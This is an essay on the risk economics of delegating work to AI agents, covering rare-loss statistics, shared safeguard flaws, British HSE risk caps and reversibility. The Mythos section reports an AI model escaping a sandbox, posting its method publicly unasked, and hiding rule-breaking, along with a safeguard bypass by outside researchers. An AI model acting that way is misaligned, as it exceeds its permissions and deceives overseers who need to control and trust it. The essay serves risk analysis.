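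The firm could take a long time to find this out. The event doesn't happen in about 91% of months, and in those months the accounts show the same $228,000 as before. There is a 34% chance that it won't happen in a full year of 10,800 production tasks. A manager reviewing the safeguard after such a year would see a large gain and no sign of a problem.

### What a clean record can rule out

Under the statistical rule of three, an event that hasn't occurred in *n* independent trials probably has a rate below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. At a rate of exactly 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no events would be about e^(−3), or 5%. A year of 10,800 tasks without the event therefore rules out only rates above 1 in 3,600.

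| Chance of the $5 million loss per task (invented) | Expected rare loss per task | Net value per task | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,600 | $1,389 | −$1,189 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500 | −$300 | 34% |
| 1 in 25,000 | $200 | $0 | 65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 | +$150 | 90% |

The production tasks are worth delegating only if the rate is below 1 in 25,000. To establish that from a clean record alone, the firm would need 75,000 tasks without the loss, which would take almost seven years. By then it would have changed its model and its safeguard many times. The firm could also fail this test even if the tasks were worth delegating. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, it would have a 53% chance of suffering the loss at least once in 75,000 tasks.

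A clean year is still some evidence of a lower rate. Someone who began the year thinking that rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 were equally likely should end it about 73% confident in the lower one. But that leaves a 27% chance that each production task loses money on average.

The firm can learn faster by studying the steps that lead to the loss. Suppose the agent attempts a dangerous deletion in 1 task in 100, the safeguard misses 1 in 10 of those, and the backups fail 1 time in 10. Each of these rates is high enough to measure in months. If the steps fail independently, multiplying the rates gives a loss in 1 task in 10,000. But if the password that lets the agent past the safeguard also lets it delete the backups, the backups fail whenever the safeguard does, and the loss rate is 1 in 1,000.

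### One flaw, many users

Failures can also coincide across firms. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same safeguard, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $5 million. If the failures are independent, about ten firms take that loss each year. If the only possible failure is a flaw in the shared safeguard that hits every firm at once, there is a 1% chance each year that the firms lose $5 billion in total, and otherwise they lose nothing. In both cases, the average total loss is $50 million a year and each firm's annual risk is 1%.

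An insurer with $100 million to pay claims would run out in less than 0.2% of years if the failures were independent. With the shared flaw, it would run out in 1% of years, leaving $4.9 billion unpaid.

Pooling the firms' records doesn't solve the problem. Together they complete 10.8 million production tasks a year. If failures are independent and no task goes badly wrong in a year, the rule of three puts the rate of serious failures at no more than 1 in 3.6 million tasks. But for a shared flaw that either appears in a given year or doesn't, a year of pooled records is only one observation, and one clean year rules out only a yearly chance above 95%.

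Agent products have had flaws of this kind. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had agreed to trust it. Anyone running an affected version could be exposed, however carefully they answered later prompts. But a component that many people use also gets more testing. Anthropic found that the standard, long-tested parts of its sandboxes had been dependable, while a part it had built itself had failed. A shared safeguard may therefore fail less often than a homemade one, but its failures may do far more damage.

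### When the total matters whatever the benefit

Sometimes the people or institutions that deal with harm can handle only a limited amount. Suppose the firm's support staff can repair the damage from up to 15 production harms a month, and beyond that customers lose their orders for good. With 900 production tasks and an average of nine harms a month, harms exceed that limit in about 2% of months. If the firm doubles its production tasks, the average rises to 18 and harms exceed the limit in about 71% of months, even though each task is as safe as before. The same could happen to a bank's fraud team or a court.

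If use doubles, harm per task must halve to keep total harm constant. If use grows tenfold, harm per task must fall by 90%. A safeguard that catches 80% of harmful actions would then have to catch 98%, letting through 2% instead of 20%. Another tenfold increase would require it to catch 99.8%.

The total also matters when a single loss ends the activity. Suppose the $5 million loss occurs at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and would close the firm permanently. Each production task still gains $150 on average. Over ten years, the firm would earn about $13 million on average, even after allowing for the income it loses by closing, compared with about $5.8 million from protected routine tasks alone. But it would have a 66% chance of closing in that time. An investor who owned shares in a hundred such firms might reasonably accept that risk. The firm's employees and the customers who rely on it might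 prefer the smaller, safer income.

A firm that can't pay for a disaster may also ignore part of the loss. If the firm has only $1 million to lose, it might count the 1 in 10,000 risk as $100 a task instead of $500. Each production task would then seem to gain $100, even though it loses $300 when everyone's gains and losses are counted.

### How British regulators combine a rate with a limit

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, has long had to decide when a benefit justifies a risk of death. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable "whatever the level of benefits", except in exceptional circumstances. Risks in the bottom region are small enough that HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions. People tolerate the risks in between for their benefits, provided someone has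 assessed them properly and keeps them as low as is reasonably practicable. Weighing costs against benefits is therefore the main test below the top region, but it doesn't determine where that region begins. HSE sets a boundary there because cost-benefit analysis puts no upper limit on risk.

HSE suggests limiting an individual's annual risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for other people whom an activity endangers for the sake of society. It treats 1 in a million as the upper boundary of its lowest risk region. HSE proposes a separate limit for single accidents that kill 50 or more people, treating the risk as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

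An accident that kills fifty people once in 5,000 years causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year, and HSE puts it at the edge of what is tolerable. A hundred workers who each face an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year also average 0.01 deaths a year, but HSE puts this case well within what is tolerable because each worker's risk is only a tenth of the individual limit.

On the earlier invented figures, each of the firm's customers has about a 1.8% chance a month of losing an order to an ordinary production harm. If the agent deleted the whole database in one production task in a million, that would add only about 0.09 percentage points to each customer's monthly risk. But when a deletion did happen, all 10,000 customers would lose their orders on the same day, and a limit on individual risk would barely account for that.

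HSE applies the 50-death limit to a whole site, counting all the chemical units that one company controls there. Otherwise, a company could run ten units that each had a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such an accident. Each unit would meet the limit, but the site's risk would be about 1 in 1,000, five times the limit. A cap on risk from agents also needs to cover all of a firm's agents together. If it applied to each agent or task separately, the firm could stay within it while adding agents indefinitely, and the total risk would keep growing.

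The British limit is less firm in practice than it sounds. HSE based it on the risk that ministers had judged just tolerable at one group of installations on Canvey Island in the Thames, and warns that it may not suit very different hazards. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document for inspectors of major chemical sites, states that the policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and that companies were to make affordable improvements voluntarily.

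The guidance also describes a compromise between a cap and an ordinary cost-benefit test. An operator has to adopt a reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit rises as the risk approaches the upper limit. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum ratio of ten, so an operator close to the limit might have to spend £10 to prevent £1 of expected harm. The firm could adopt a similar rule for its database and spend more on protection than the average loss would justify.

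### The model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small number of partners for defensive security work because of the damage it could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability could help defenders repair software or attackers break in. Anthropic later said the model's "blast radius", the damage it could theoretically do, was too high to ship it.

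This was a limit on damage, but a looser one than HSE's. No published threshold required the decision, and Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it either. Anthropic also rated catastrophic risk from the model as low. The decision kept some of the benefit, since the partners maintained important software and could start repairing it.

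The system card also describes something close to risk compensation. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour best matched what its developers intended, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The card compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs. Anthropic's staff had come to use the model widely, often giving it more access and checking on it less.

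The failures were rare but could be serious. In one test, a simulated user asked an earlier version to escape from a sandbox and contact a researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Earlier versions also broke rules and tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. At a rate of 0.001%, 100 million interactions would include 1,000 such cases.

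The general restriction on this level of capability lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on June 9. Anthropic added classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, the same model with some of these safeguards removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to a public release in under three months. Like the firm's safeguard, the classifiers led to much wider use of a dangerous capability, and Anthropic regarded that as their purpose.

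Three days later, the release also showed how one flaw can affect every user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and general access to Fable 5 didn't return until July 1. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models could do what the researchers had reported, which suggests that the bypass itself added little danger, yet every user lost access at once. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

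Anthropic still restricts Mythos to approved organisations, and the same question has come up for stronger models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people at the companies think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Keeping such models for internal use, one option under debate, would limit who can misuse them. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

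### The case against caps

A cap can prevent more good than harm. HSE itself gives the example of electricity, which kills several people in Britain every year but saves many more by providing light and heat and running life-support machines. A strict limit on deaths from electricity could make people less safe if it ignored the lives electricity saves.

Caps on agents could have the same fault if they ignore the people whom agents replace. Suppose the firm's staff used to do the production tasks, with a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing the $5 million loss on each task. They would cause an average of 2.16 such losses a year, compared with the agent's 1.08. A rule that agents may cause no more than one a year would keep the work with the staff and double the expected losses. The firm should therefore apply the cap to the work, whoever does it. If nobody did the work before, this comparison doesn't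 favor the agent, because all of its losses are new.

According to HSE, critics also argue that fixed limits push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases, which alarms people and makes safety cost more than it is worth. Almost any agent with internet access could cause a disaster in some imaginable chain of events, so a cap based only on imagined disasters would rule out nearly everything. Whoever sets a cap should also state how much the forgone work costs. If the true rate of the $5 million loss is 1 in 100,000, refusing the production tasks costs the firm an average of $1.6 million a year.

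These are good reasons to set few caps and set them carefully, but weaker reasons to rely on averages alone, because the firm can't tell from its records whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000.

### Let reversibility decide which test applies

Limiting the damage is often easier than establishing the probability. Suppose the firm keeps a copy of its order database where the agent can't reach it, so that a deletion costs $200,000 in delays instead of $5 million. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls from $500 a task to $20, and the firm gains $180 from each production task. Even at 1 in 3,600, the highest rate that a year without a deletion can't rule out, it would gain about $144 a task. The firm no longer needs to know the exact rate, because the copy makes a deletion reversible.

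Bhatia and Neuman argue that reversibility should be the main factor in deciding how confident a system must be before it acts, because it determines whether a failure can be remedied. Other researchers treat it as one factor among several. Reversibility alone would be too crude a test for the firm, since a sent email can't be undone but is usually harmless. The size of the loss also matters, including the total across all the firm's agents.

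| Type of loss | How to judge the task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | By net value, including the cost of undoing it | A bad edit to a file with a saved copy |
| Irreversible but small, and unrelated to other losses | By net value, with the loss counted in full | A wrong email to one customer |
| Irreversible and too large to absorb, alone or in total | By a cap first, then by net value within the cap | Deleting the order database and its backups |

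Bhatia and Neuman want the system to explain the choice to the user before taking an irreversible step, so that the user decides which loss to accept. People approve most prompts with little thought, so this will work only if such prompts are rare. They could be rare, because only about 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, and most of those were probably minor.

A task can move from one row to another as delegation grows. One wrong email to one customer belongs in the second row. If the firm lets the agent write to all 10,000 customers at once, a single mistake could reach all of them, so the firm should limit how many emails the agent can send before a person looks at them.
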